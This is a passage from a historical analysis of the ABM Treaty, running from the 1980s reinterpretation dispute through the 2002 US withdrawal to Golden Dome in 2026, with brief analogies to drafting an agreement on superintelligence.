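Nunn published a three-part review in March 1987, covering the Senate's hearings, the two countries' later conduct and the negotiations. He found Sofaer wrong on all three and accused him and his colleagues of a "complete and total misrepresentation" of parts of the record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap*. Sofaer admitted that his work on the Senate hearings was incomplete and blamed young lawyers on his staff, but he still maintained that the Soviets had never agreed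 to ban the tests Reagan wanted.

He also argued that much of what officials had told the Senate did not bind the president. The White House later said that an explanation was binding only if officials had communicated it authoritatively and the Senate had generally understood and relied on it. Senators could rarely prove this about a technical clause, so a president could have reinterpreted many treaties.

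Congress responded by refusing to pay for SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*, Republicans held up the defence bill containing the restriction but gave way after Nunn threatened to delay a vote on Robert Bork, Reagan's Supreme Court nominee. Congress passed a modified version of the restriction in late 1987 and renewed it in the following years.

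The dispute also affected the next treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. When senators considered it in 1988, they demanded its entire negotiating record (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012) and made their consent conditional on future presidents keeping to the interpretation officials had given the Senate. One senator warned in The New York Review of Books that using secret records to interpret treaties had "resolved nothing" and set a dangerous precedent. Harbour adds that foreign governments have less reason to make concessions to the United States if a later president can reinterpret what they received in return.

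### A disagreement about the goal

SDI may not have needed the broad reading at the time. In March 1987 the physicist Sidney Drell told Nitze that for about ten years neither reading would hold up necessary work, according to an editorial note in Foreign Relations of the United States. Engineers had to cut the weight of an interceptor's guidance package from some 20 pounds to about two, and they could do most of that work in laboratories. Nitze's contacts in the programme disagreed, saying they needed realistic tests in space. But when Nitze asked SDI's managers which tests they would run under the broad reading, they refused to discuss the details. A Pentagon advisory panel nonetheless complained in 1988 that the dispute was harming the programme more than anything else.

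Reagan's advisers also disliked the treaty's purpose. In *ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the White House's instructions for that August's review conference, Reagan forbade the American delegates to accept any wording that suggested mutual vulnerability was "a workable long-term security solution". The document calls mutual vulnerability the treaty's conceptual basis. SDI's stated aim was deterrence that relied increasingly on defences. Reagan also told the delegates to avoid discussing the precise legal meaning of the treaty's articles, although it had been in dispute for nearly three years.

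This helps explain why legal evidence persuaded so few people in the administration. People who want both countries to remain vulnerable consider a ban on testing as important as a ban on deployment, because they see a weapon test in orbit as an early step towards breakout. Those who want to escape vulnerability see the same test as progress towards safety, and an ambiguous clause as an opportunity. Reagan could have proposed an amendment, but that needed Soviet consent. He could also have withdrawn from the treaty with six months' notice, but that would have meant an open fight with Congress and the allies. Reinterpretation seemed to avoid both problems.

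The Soviets refused for several years to conclude a treaty cutting long-range missiles unless the Americans accepted the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev avoided the dispute by telling their negotiators to draft a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972", which each side could interpret in its own way. The Soviets dropped their condition in September 1989, but warned that they might leave the new treaty if the Americans went beyond the narrow reading. President Bush kept the broad reading as official policy, though Congress would not fund tests that depended on it. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that it accepted the narrow reading.

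### Writing rules for unknown weapons

Article II combines a definition by purpose with a list of devices, and Sofaer's argument depended on how the two are connected. A definition by purpose does not go out of date as a list does, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide whether each new device fits it. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would face the same choice and would know even less about what the banned technology would consist of.

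Some Soviets wanted to update the list. Roald Sagdeev, a leading Soviet space scientist, suggested to Drell that "radars" should include optical and infrared sensors, "launchers" should include space stations, and "interceptors" should include beam weapons. In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed that experts from both countries agree on which devices to keep out of space. Lists like these would have settled many arguments about particular tests. But to negotiate one, a country has to reveal something about its research, which Nixon had been unwilling to do in 1971.

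Someone must also apply the definition when the two sides disagree. The Standing Consultative Commission could not impose an answer, and the Soviets could only complain or withhold other agreements. Much of the effective resistance to the American reinterpretation came from the Senate, which had its own powers to defend and could help cut off funding. The Soviet Union had no comparable legislature in the 1980s, so the Americans could not have counted on the same protection if Moscow had reinterpreted the treaty.

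Accepting the narrow reading still left a gap in the definition. The treaty restricted defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles but not defences against shorter-range ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty drew no precise line between the two.

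## 1993 to 2002: new threats, failed amendments and the American withdrawal

The missing line became a practical problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia and the Americans had difficulty stopping them. The United States wanted better theatre missile defences, meaning defences against such weapons. The ABM Treaty allowed them as long as neither country gave them the ability to counter strategic missiles or tested them in an ABM mode.

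Defences against shorter-range missiles are hard to distinguish from defences against intercontinental ones because the two jobs are similar. The farther a missile flies, the faster its warhead comes down. A missile has to reach about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres, and about 7 to travel 10,000. An interceptor that can reliably hit the slower missile has some chance against the faster one, especially if satellites and distant radars guide it. Ronald Lehman, who directed the US arms control agency under the first President Bush, told senators in 1999 that technology had blurred the distinction between ABM systems and other equipment, including air defences and early-warning sensors. His testimony is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ballistic Missiles* (2000), the record of eight hearings on missile threats and the future of the treaty.

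### Three kilometres per second

In November 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that a theatre defence would comply with the treaty if its owner tested it only against missiles with speeds up to 5 kilometres per second and ranges up to 3,500 kilometres. Each country could check this by watching the other's flight tests. According to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, the Russians asked two months later to limit interceptor speeds as well, to 3 kilometres per second. An interceptor has only minutes to reach its target, so one flying at 5.5 kilometres per second can cover more than three times the area of one flying at 3.

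The Americans refused because the limit would have ruled out faster interceptors that the Navy and Air Force wanted. The two sides settled the rules for slow interceptors first. Russia would not sign without an agreement on fast interceptors too, so the United States cancelled the signing ceremony in October 1996.

They signed both on 26 September 1997. The demarcation agreements, as people called them, set these limits:

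| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed of test targets | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum range of test targets | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Did meeting these limits guarantee compliance with the treaty? | Yes | No |

For the faster interceptors, each government would have to judge for itself whether a system complied, and the others could object in the Standing Consultative Commission. The agreements banned space-based theatre interceptors. The governments also promised that no theatre defence would pose a "realistic threat" to another's strategic forces, which again required the kind of judgement that the numerical limits were meant to avoid.

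None of this took effect. The agreements could enter into force only together with a memorandum, signed the same day, on which countries had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations when it broke up in 1991. It named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which would share one ABM site, at Moscow, and 15 test launchers. It made practical sense to include the smaller countries, because the main Soviet test range was in Kazakhstan. But all five signatories had to ratify the memorandum, which in the United States meant submitting it to the Senate.

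Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the treaty had expired with the Soviet Union. In his view, the memorandum would create a new treaty, and a vote on it would decide whether to have an ABM treaty at all. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that a president can recognise successor states, and that nobody had demanded new treaties when Yugoslavia broke up. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, saw no reason to limit the defences of three countries that had no long-range missiles, or to give the president of Belarus "some sort of veto" over American defences.

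Clinton had promised in May 1997 to submit the memorandum, but he never did. Helms accused him of holding it back because he expected the Senate to reject it. If so, the delay was prudent, since a defeat could have ended the treaty as well as the demarcation agreements.

### Missiles from smaller countries

In 1996 the Clinton administration adopted a plan called "3+3". Engineers would spend three years developing a national missile defence, which the government could then deploy within another three if a threat appeared. The plan relied on the United States having at least three years' warning of a new missile.

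A commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence, challenged that assumption in July 1998. It concluded that North Korea or Iran could acquire the means to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years, the Americans might not know about the decision. New missile powers could move faster than the Americans and Soviets had because they could buy foreign help and did not need accurate or reliable missiles. They had also become better at hiding their work.

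The nine members were unanimous, including Richard Garwin, who had argued in 1968 that even China could defeat a light defence. But Congress had not asked them how to respond to the threat, and they still disagreed about that. Their report was strong evidence that warning might be short, but not that a defence would work.

On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 missile over Japan. It had a third stage that the Americans had not expected, which mattered because extra stages extend a missile's range. The following March the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, and the House passed a similar bill by 317 to 105. The final act made it American policy to deploy a defence of the whole territory against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible".

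That was hard to reconcile with Article I of the treaty. Clinton signed the act in July 1999 but said that no decision on deployment had been made. He would decide the next year, after considering the threat, the cost, the test results and the effect on arms control. Thad Cochran, the bill's Republican sponsor, objected that Clinton was reinterpreting a law he could have vetoed. Cochran wanted him to tell the Russians plainly that the treaty had to change.

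### Attempts to amend

An earlier attempt to amend the treaty had looked more promising. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, proposed a global missile defence that Russia and the United States would run together. The first Bush administration responded that September with a draft that would have allowed each country six sites, with 150 interceptors per site, and unlimited development and testing. Clinton withdrew the draft in 1993.

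Several witnesses in 1999 thought the United States had missed a chance. Keith Payne of the National Institute for Public Policy argued that Yeltsin had disproved the theory behind the treaty by endorsing missile defence and cuts in nuclear weapons at the same time. But according to NTI, Yeltsin's proposal also called for "faithful observance" of the ABM Treaty, so he may not have meant to endorse an American system with 900 interceptors.

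Clinton asked for much less. In October 1999 his administration offered to help Russia finish an early-warning radar near Irkutsk and to share American radar data if Russia would accept changes to the treaty. Russia refused. In January 2000 the Americans proposed a draft protocol that would let each country use its 100 interceptors to defend its whole territory, with the American ones in Alaska. Each country could also build one new ABM radar and use its existing early-warning radars to guide the defence. Either side would be able to ask for talks on a larger system from March 2001.

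The radars explain Russia's refusal better than the interceptors do. The treaty already allowed each country a hundred interceptors, which could do little against thousands of Russian warheads. But the protocol would have let the Americans legally prepare a nationwide radar network, and Russia would have lost the years of warning that the radar limits were meant to give. Russia's arsenal was also likely to shrink for lack of money. In the worked example's formula, *D* would stay at 100 for a while, but *N* was falling and the Americans had already reserved the right to ask for a larger *D*.

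Russia also complained that spring that an American-built radar at Vardø, in northern Norway, could serve a missile defence. The Americans answered that it was for tracking objects in space, the same explanation the Soviets had given for their radar at Krasnoyarsk.

In June 2000 Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called the treaty a cornerstone of strategic stability while acknowledging the threat from new missiles. American officials took this as permission to amend the treaty, but the Russians said it was not. In September Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

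### The case for leaving and the case for staying

Woolsey testified in favour of leaving the treaty, although he had helped to negotiate it as a junior adviser and had supported it for years. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had never liked the Soviets' ability to destroy the United States, but had accepted the treaty for two reasons. First, no foreseeable defence could have stopped an all-out Soviet attack, so the Americans were giving up little. Second, Soviet missiles threatened so many American silos and bombers that retaliation might have depended on submarines alone, and the submarines' missiles had to be able to get through Soviet defences.

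By 1999, Woolsey thought, the second reason had disappeared. Russia no longer threatened Western Europe with a huge army, and its missiles no longer endangered much of the American deterrent. The United States therefore had no particular need to limit Russian defences, but in exchange for those limits it was still leaving itself open to attack by North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

Payne said that deterrence had failed fairly often over many centuries because leaders can be misinformed, isolated or irrational. Helms doubted that Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il would respond to threats as the Soviets had. Payne also quoted, and disagreed with, a counterargument from Joseph Nye, a former Pentagon official, who asked why deterrence would not stop 20 Chinese missiles if it had stopped 10,000 Soviet ones. Biden added that the human failings Payne described would affect a missile defence too.

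Kissinger now told senators not to let the treaty stand in the way of missile defence. He complained that he could not see how missile defence could be both unworkable and destabilizing, as scientists claimed. It can be both because, as the worked example shows, the same system can fail against a full attack and succeed against what remains after a first strike. Kissinger's better argument, which Peters also made later, was that even an imperfect defence discourages small attacks.

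General Eugene Habiger, who had recently commanded American nuclear forces, was the strongest witness against leaving the treaty. He also wanted a missile defence, and the Rumsfeld report had persuaded him that the country needed one soon. But he had dealt with senior Russian officers for years and found them "very paranoid" about American technology. The treaty reassured them that the Americans would not race ahead, and he thought withdrawing would do great harm. He preferred to build a wider defence with the Russians.

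Biden argued that North Korea might one day have a handful of missiles that could cross the Pacific, while Russia already had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States. He warned that leaving the treaty could put at risk further cuts in those warheads, as well as Russian help in securing nuclear material and keeping weapons scientists from working abroad. If North Korea was the real worry, he suggested, the United States and Russia could put boost-phase interceptors near Vladivostok, which would be cheaper and more effective.

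Few people at the hearings liked Clinton's compromise. Woolsey thought that one or two sites would be nearly useless against a missile fired from a ship offshore. Biden observed that most of the technical witnesses would not support the planned system if it was the only one the country built. Many supporters of missile defence wanted interceptors at sea and in space, which no small amendment to the treaty could have allowed.

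### The tests the treaty forbade

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and made Rumsfeld his secretary of defence. In a speech on 1 May Bush called for moving beyond the treaty. His administration argued that Russia was no longer an enemy, that the new enemies might not be deterred, and that the treaty prevented the tests needed to find out which defences worked.

The last claim was true of some tests. In June the general in charge of the programme said that all American testing so far had complied with the treaty. In July a Pentagon review identified three plans that might not: building a test site in Alaska, tracking long-range missiles with radars on ships, and using ABM and other radars together during a test. According to Burr, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, argued that the treaty prohibited nearly any ABM test that was not ground-based.

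The Alaskan site, at Fort Greely, was the hardest to justify under the treaty. Its five silos were officially for testing, but the Pentagon also wanted to use them in an emergency, which would make them a small operational defence at a place the treaty did not permit. The ship and radar tests could wait, and the Pentagon postponed some tests that autumn.

Putin offered to let the tests continue when he met Bush in Shanghai on 21 October. The White House's record of the conversation became public in 2025 after a lawsuit by the National Security Archive. Putin said he had refused to change a single comma of the treaty for Clinton, but that some changes were now possible. He proposed negotiating a replacement. Meanwhile, the Americans could "keep testing four to five years" under the existing treaty, perhaps with new parameters. If Bush preferred to withdraw, Putin said, Russia would act calmly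 and would not stir up anti-American feeling.

That last promise weakened Putin's bargaining position considerably. Bush wanted an agreement but said he could proceed without one. On 8 November, according to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), he telephoned Putin and gave him a choice. The United States would either test freely, in violation of the treaty, and share information with Moscow, or withdraw. They met again at Bush's Texas ranch a few days later but did not settle the matter. The Russians wanted to keep some limits on future defences, and the Americans did not.

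### Six months' notice

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice of withdrawal under Article XV. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the diplomatic note and Bush's speech. In the note, the United States named the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its "supreme interests", as the treaty required. It said that several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were prepared to use them against the United States, and that some states were developing long-range missiles.

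These were mostly trends that had been under way for years. The most extraordinary recent event was the attack of 11 September, which Bush mentioned in his speech, but the attackers had used airliners rather than missiles. Because the treaty did not define "extraordinary", Russia could call the reasons inadequate but had no way to contest them. Anyone writing an exit clause for an AI agreement would face the same problem. In 1972 Gerard Smith had warned that the United States might leave if the Soviets did not accept further limits on their missiles. The 2001 note mentioned Russian missiles only indirectly, if at all, by describing relations with Russia as cooperative.

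The United States sent the withdrawal note to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. This is hard to reconcile with Helms's theory that the treaty had already lapsed, because a state doesn't need to give notice of withdrawal from a lapsed treaty.

Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. PBS (2001) quoted him as saying that Russia had long possessed "effective means to overcome missile defense". Bush spoke publicly of replacing mutually assured destruction with cooperation, but in Shanghai he had privately assured Putin that the United States would remain vulnerable to Russia, promising that after the planned cuts in nuclear weapons "you can still overwhelm us offensively".

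Putin also got a treaty on nuclear cuts during the six months' wait. The Americans had originally wanted to make the cuts without a formal agreement, but in February 2002 they agreed to work on a binding one. The two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty in Moscow on 24 May.

The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia withdrew from START II, a 1993 agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The withdrawal left Russia free to keep those missiles, but it was a fairly mild response because START II had never taken effect. Russian officials had also threatened to leave START I, which was in force, but Russia stayed in that treaty.

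### Why the United States left

Fear of new missile powers explains why so many Democrats voted for missile defence, but not the withdrawal, since Clinton faced nearly the same threat and tried to amend the treaty. In 2001, none of the three countries that most worried the Rumsfeld Commission had a missile in service that could reach the American mainland.

Technology explains when the United States withdrew better than it explains why. The Pentagon planned to start building at Fort Greely in the spring of 2002, so the United States needed to leave or amend the treaty by about then. But it had no proven national defence to deploy, and Putin had offered to allow several more years of testing. A government that mainly wanted to learn what worked could have explored that offer further.

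Some Americans had wanted to leave the treaty before the Rumsfeld report. In *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, the Heritage Foundation recalls that its study group recommended overturning the treaty in 1995, when people thought the idea was mad. An amendment would not have satisfied those who objected to mutual vulnerability in principle, or to any foreign say in American defences. Such objections are probably the best explanation of why Bush chose withdrawal when Clinton had not, though not a complete one, because Clinton never received an offer like Putin's.

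But Reagan had disliked the treaty too, and he stayed in it. The biggest change since the 1980s was that Russia could no longer keep up. In 1972 even Laird, who wanted American defences, had accepted limits because he feared that the Soviets would build more than Congress would pay for. By 2001 nobody in Washington seriously expected a Russian nationwide defence, so the Americans gained almost nothing from the limits on Moscow, and Putin had little to threaten them with. Without parity, the United States had little to lose by withdrawing, and an administration that already disliked the treaty did so.

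## 2002 to 2026: what followed the end of the treaty

Opponents of withdrawing from the ABM Treaty predicted an arms race, while supporters predicted that Russia would adjust and that the United States would finally get a missile defence that worked. For about fifteen years after the treaty ended in June 2002, the supporters seemed to be right. Russia adjusted, and both countries kept cutting their deployed warheads. But the defence was a disappointment, and since 2018 the opponents' prediction has looked much more plausible.

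### The defence that the United States built

The United States put its first interceptors into silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 2004. In March 2013, soon after a North Korean nuclear test, the Pentagon ordered an increase from 30 interceptors to 44. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, reached that number in November 2017, with 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Like Spartan, they intercept their targets in space, but they carry no nuclear warhead. Each releases a small "kill vehicle" that steers itself into the incoming warhead.

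After leaving the treaty, the United States built fewer than half of the 100 interceptors the treaty had allowed. However, it built them in places the treaty did not permit and to defend the whole country, which the treaty prohibited.

By 2024 the system had cost more than $63 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*. In 2002 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had expected $58 billion to $64 billion to buy 375 interceptors at three sites by 2015, as reported in Inside Defense's *CBO Says Robust NMD System Could Cost $64 Billion Through 2015*. The money bought about an eighth as many interceptors, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

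The interceptors have hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests by the Arms Control Association's count. The Missile Defense Agency counted 12 of 19 in 2021. Analysts disagree about which results to call successes. In a 2006 test, the interceptor hit its target but did not kill it, as Grego (2014) notes in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The tests were also fairly easy. A director of the agency told senators in 2013 that they took place in "a controlled, scripted environment", and the agency first tested the system against a target of intercontinental range in May 2017, thirteen years after deploying it. That test succeeded, and the Pentagon's testing office then credited the system with a "demonstrated capability" against a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

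In a real attack, the operators would fire several interceptors at each warhead. The record of 12 hits in 21 attempts suggests that each interceptor has a 57% chance of success. If four are fired at each warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads, and all four will miss a given warhead about 3% of the time. The 3% figure assumes that one miss does not make the next more likely, but a decoy that fools the first kill vehicle may well fool the other three, which have similar sensors. *D* in the worked example's formula is therefore about 11, and possibly much less.

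Adding interceptors to the system is expensive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact sheet* (2021, since updated) puts the expected price of each next-generation interceptor at $498 million. Four of them, meant to stop one extra warhead, would cost about $2 billion, far more than a rival would pay for that warhead. The system clearly fails Nitze's test of cost-effectiveness at the margin, although that matters less against North Korea, which has little money to spend on an arms race.

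Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better. The Army's THAAD interceptors succeeded in 16 of 20 tests and the Navy's SM-3 in 40 of 50. In April 2024 Israeli and American forces stopped the vast majority of more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran fired at Israel. But the ABM Treaty had allowed defences of this kind, so their success is poor evidence that the United States needed to leave it. The treaty would have prohibited a November 2020 test in which an improved version of the ship-based SM-3 hit a target that imitated an ICBM.

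After upgrades, the American PAVE PAWS early-warning radars that worried the Soviets in 1978 now help track missiles for a nationwide defence, as do the radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

### Fewer warheads and the loss of START II

Russia did not answer the American interceptors by deploying more warheads. The two countries agreed on lower and lower limits:

| Treaty | In force | Limit on each side's deployed strategic warheads |
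|---|---|---|
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 from February 2018 |

The treaties used different counting rules, so the real fall was slightly less steep than the table suggests, but it was still large. In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549. Supporters of withdrawal can fairly point out that the simplest version of the arms-race forecast was wrong. But both governments had other reasons to cut. Russia could not afford to replace all its ageing Soviet missiles, and both countries had many more warheads than they had a use for.

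START II is the loss easiest to trace to the withdrawal. When the Russian parliament approved START II in 2000, it reserved Russia's right to abandon the agreement if the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia did so in 2002. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the kind that create the strongest incentive to strike first. Without the ban, Russia kept its old ones and began deploying a new one, Yars, around 2010.

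Cost is another explanation even here. Putting several warheads on one missile costs less than building several missiles, so a poor country trying to keep up with the United States had good reason to do it anyway. The United States had taken the extra warheads off its Minuteman missiles by 2014, although no treaty in force required it to.

When Russia signed New START in 2010, it warned that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences enough to threaten Russian forces. Russia never used that warning as grounds for leaving, but missile defence was an obstacle to a further treaty. In 2013 President Obama proposed cutting deployed warheads by up to a third, and Russia declined, citing American missile defence among its reasons. Russia's seizure of Crimea the following year would have made a new treaty difficult in any case.

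### Putin's answer to missile defence

On 1 March 2018, Putin showed the Russian parliament a set of new weapons and called them a response to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed. Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, could attack over the South Pole, away from the American radars that face north. Avangard, a glider released by a missile, manoeuvres inside the atmosphere, below the altitudes where the Alaskan interceptors work. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences by travelling underwater.

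The designs are decent evidence for Putin's explanation. A country that only wanted to replace old missiles would not need a torpedo that can cross an ocean. The history of Avangard only partly supports his explanation. Soviet engineers began work on a similar glider in the 1980s in response to Reagan's SDI, and Russia was testing one by 2004. Fear of American defences probably produced Avangard, but that fear began while the treaty was still in force.

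Other weapons in the speech had more ordinary origins. Russia needed Sarmat to replace a Soviet missile built in Ukraine. Kinzhal, an air-launched missile, is mainly a regional weapon. Putin said it could beat any defence, but the Arms Control Association notes that Patriot interceptors have shot it down in Ukraine. The speech also came 17 days before a presidential election.

The sceptics' best argument is that the United States has too few interceptors to stop a Russian retaliatory strike. If a first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's 1,550 warheads, 155 would remain, and 44 interceptors might stop 11 of them. Putin said in 2001 that Russia could already overcome missile defences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a critic of missile defence, says that Russia and China cite American defences in "an effort to blame the United States for an arms race they are running".

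Still, a weapon like Avangard takes fifteen years or more to develop, so the Russians who chose it had to guess what defences the Americans would have by the 2020s. McNamara had made a similar guess about Soviet defences and overestimated them. Planners who exaggerate a threat may be sincere. The Russian response was also small. Avangard entered service in December 2019 on a handful of missiles that counted towards New START's limits.

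### China's expansion

China fits the dangerous case in the worked example better than Russia does. In the early 2000s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, each with a single warhead. If an American first strike had destroyed 90% of them, two would have survived, and even a mediocre defence might have stopped both.

China has since built a much larger nuclear force. The Pentagon estimates that China's warhead stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found roughly 320 new missile silos in three fields in northern China.

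The formula gives a rough idea of how much of this buildup the American interceptors could explain. If a first strike would destroy 90% of China's missiles and the Americans can stop 11 warheads, China needs about 110 extra warheads to cancel the defence. It has added about 400 since 2020, though not all of them can reach the United States. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because construction of the silos began around 2020, when the number of American interceptors had not changed since 2017.

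China may have expanded its nuclear arsenal to prepare for a larger American missile defence in future, but other explanations fit at least as well. Accurate conventional weapons had made China's few silos easier to destroy. China may also want to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that Xi Jinping's government sees a large arsenal as a way to make Washington accept China's rise. That would be a reason to expand even if the United States had no interceptors.

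China's official statements do not establish whether American missile defence motivated its nuclear build-up. Beijing has objected to American missile defences for decades, and it reacted furiously when the United States placed a THAAD battery in South Korea in 2017, mainly because it said the battery's radar could see deep into China. Yet the government usually says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and it rarely admits to a large build-up that it would have to explain. Missile defence was probably one of several motives, and a stronger one for China than for Russia, because the 44 interceptors could stop a significant share of the missiles launched by a small retaliatory force.

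### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. That August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that no such dialogue was under way. Moscow had offered to keep observing the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

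Missile defence had little to do with the failure to extend New START. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and gave American support for Ukraine as a main reason. The Americans were reluctant to keep limits that bound them and Russia but not China. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, accused the Americans of wanting to use their "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning the stored warheads they could load back onto their missiles.

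But missile defence may make New START harder to replace. When Putin offered in September 2025 to keep the treaty's limits for another year, he said Russia would watch American plans for interceptors in space, which could undo the arrangement. A year later his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

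Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that Beijing has for years refused to negotiate formally over nuclear weapons, on the grounds that Washington and Moscow have far more of them. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

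### Golden Dome

In 2022, the Pentagon still described its interceptors in Alaska and California as "neither intended nor capable of defeating" Russian and Chinese missiles. Trump changed that intention on 27 January 2025, when he ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. He soon named the plan Golden Dome, and Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, called it "a fundamental shift in U.S. policy".

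The order's stated reason was that the threat from next-generation strategic weapons had grown over the previous 40 years. Those weapons include the ones Putin had presented as an answer to American defences. This is the action-reaction cycle McNamara described in 1967, though it has run much more slowly than he expected.

Trump said that Golden Dome would be working before he left office in January 2029. Estimates of its cost differ by a factor of almost seven, mainly because they cover different systems:

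| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | The whole system, finished in three years | $175 billion |
| General Michael Guetlein, head of the programme, March 2026 | The next 10 years | $185 billion |
| CBO, May 2026 | 20 years, without interceptors in space | $448 billion |
| CBO, May 2026 | 20 years, with everything the order asks for | $1.2 trillion |

CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives the last figure, and Defense One (2026) reported the one above it. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, and the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it.

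Space-based interceptors would cost about $720 billion over 20 years, or about 60% of CBO's total. They would have to hit missiles during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, so they must orbit low and close to their targets. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, however, and at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. CBO estimated that engaging ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites, or 780 for each missile, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Air resistance at that height would limit each satellite's life to about five years, so the United States would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year.

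A rival that launched 20 missiles from the same area instead of ten would force the United States to roughly double the number of satellites. The rival could also use countermeasures, which Stein, Lewis and Lair consider well within the reach of Russia and China (*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026).

CBO concluded that even the full $1.2 trillion system "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from Russia or China, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The system could still weaken Russia's retaliation after a first strike, since ten missiles can carry as many as 100 warheads, a large share of the 155 that Russia might have left. CBO's version of Golden Dome is the kind of intermediate defence that worried the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1980s. Russia and China called the programme "deeply destabilizing"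 in a joint statement in May 2025.

The Pentagon's plans are more modest than the order. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was to stop attacks by rogue states and "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage, due by 2028, that would link existing defences, and a second, due by 2035, that would add new technology such as lasers. Twelve contractors passed the first round of ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The Pentagon will then decide whether to order a full constellation.

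Money is a more immediate problem. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in space. For 2027 Trump requested about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, nearly all of it through a budget procedure that doesn't require the minority party's votes. Guetlein warned in August that without funding "there is no Golden Dome" (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). By September the Senate Republican leader thought the extra money was unlikely to come. In November the Senate's Republican-led appropriators instead offered $9.4 billion from the regular budget, according to their summary, *Defense, 2027*. Congress had also done more than the Soviets to limit the earlier Safeguard and SDI programmes.

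### How long the effects took

Putin presented his new weapons almost 16 years after the ABM Treaty ended, and researchers found China's silo fields after 19 years. An American president ordered a missile defence against Russia and China after more than 22 years, and the last limit on American and Russian warheads expired after nearly 24. Anyone who had judged the rival predictions in 2012, before any of these events, would have sided with the supporters of withdrawal.

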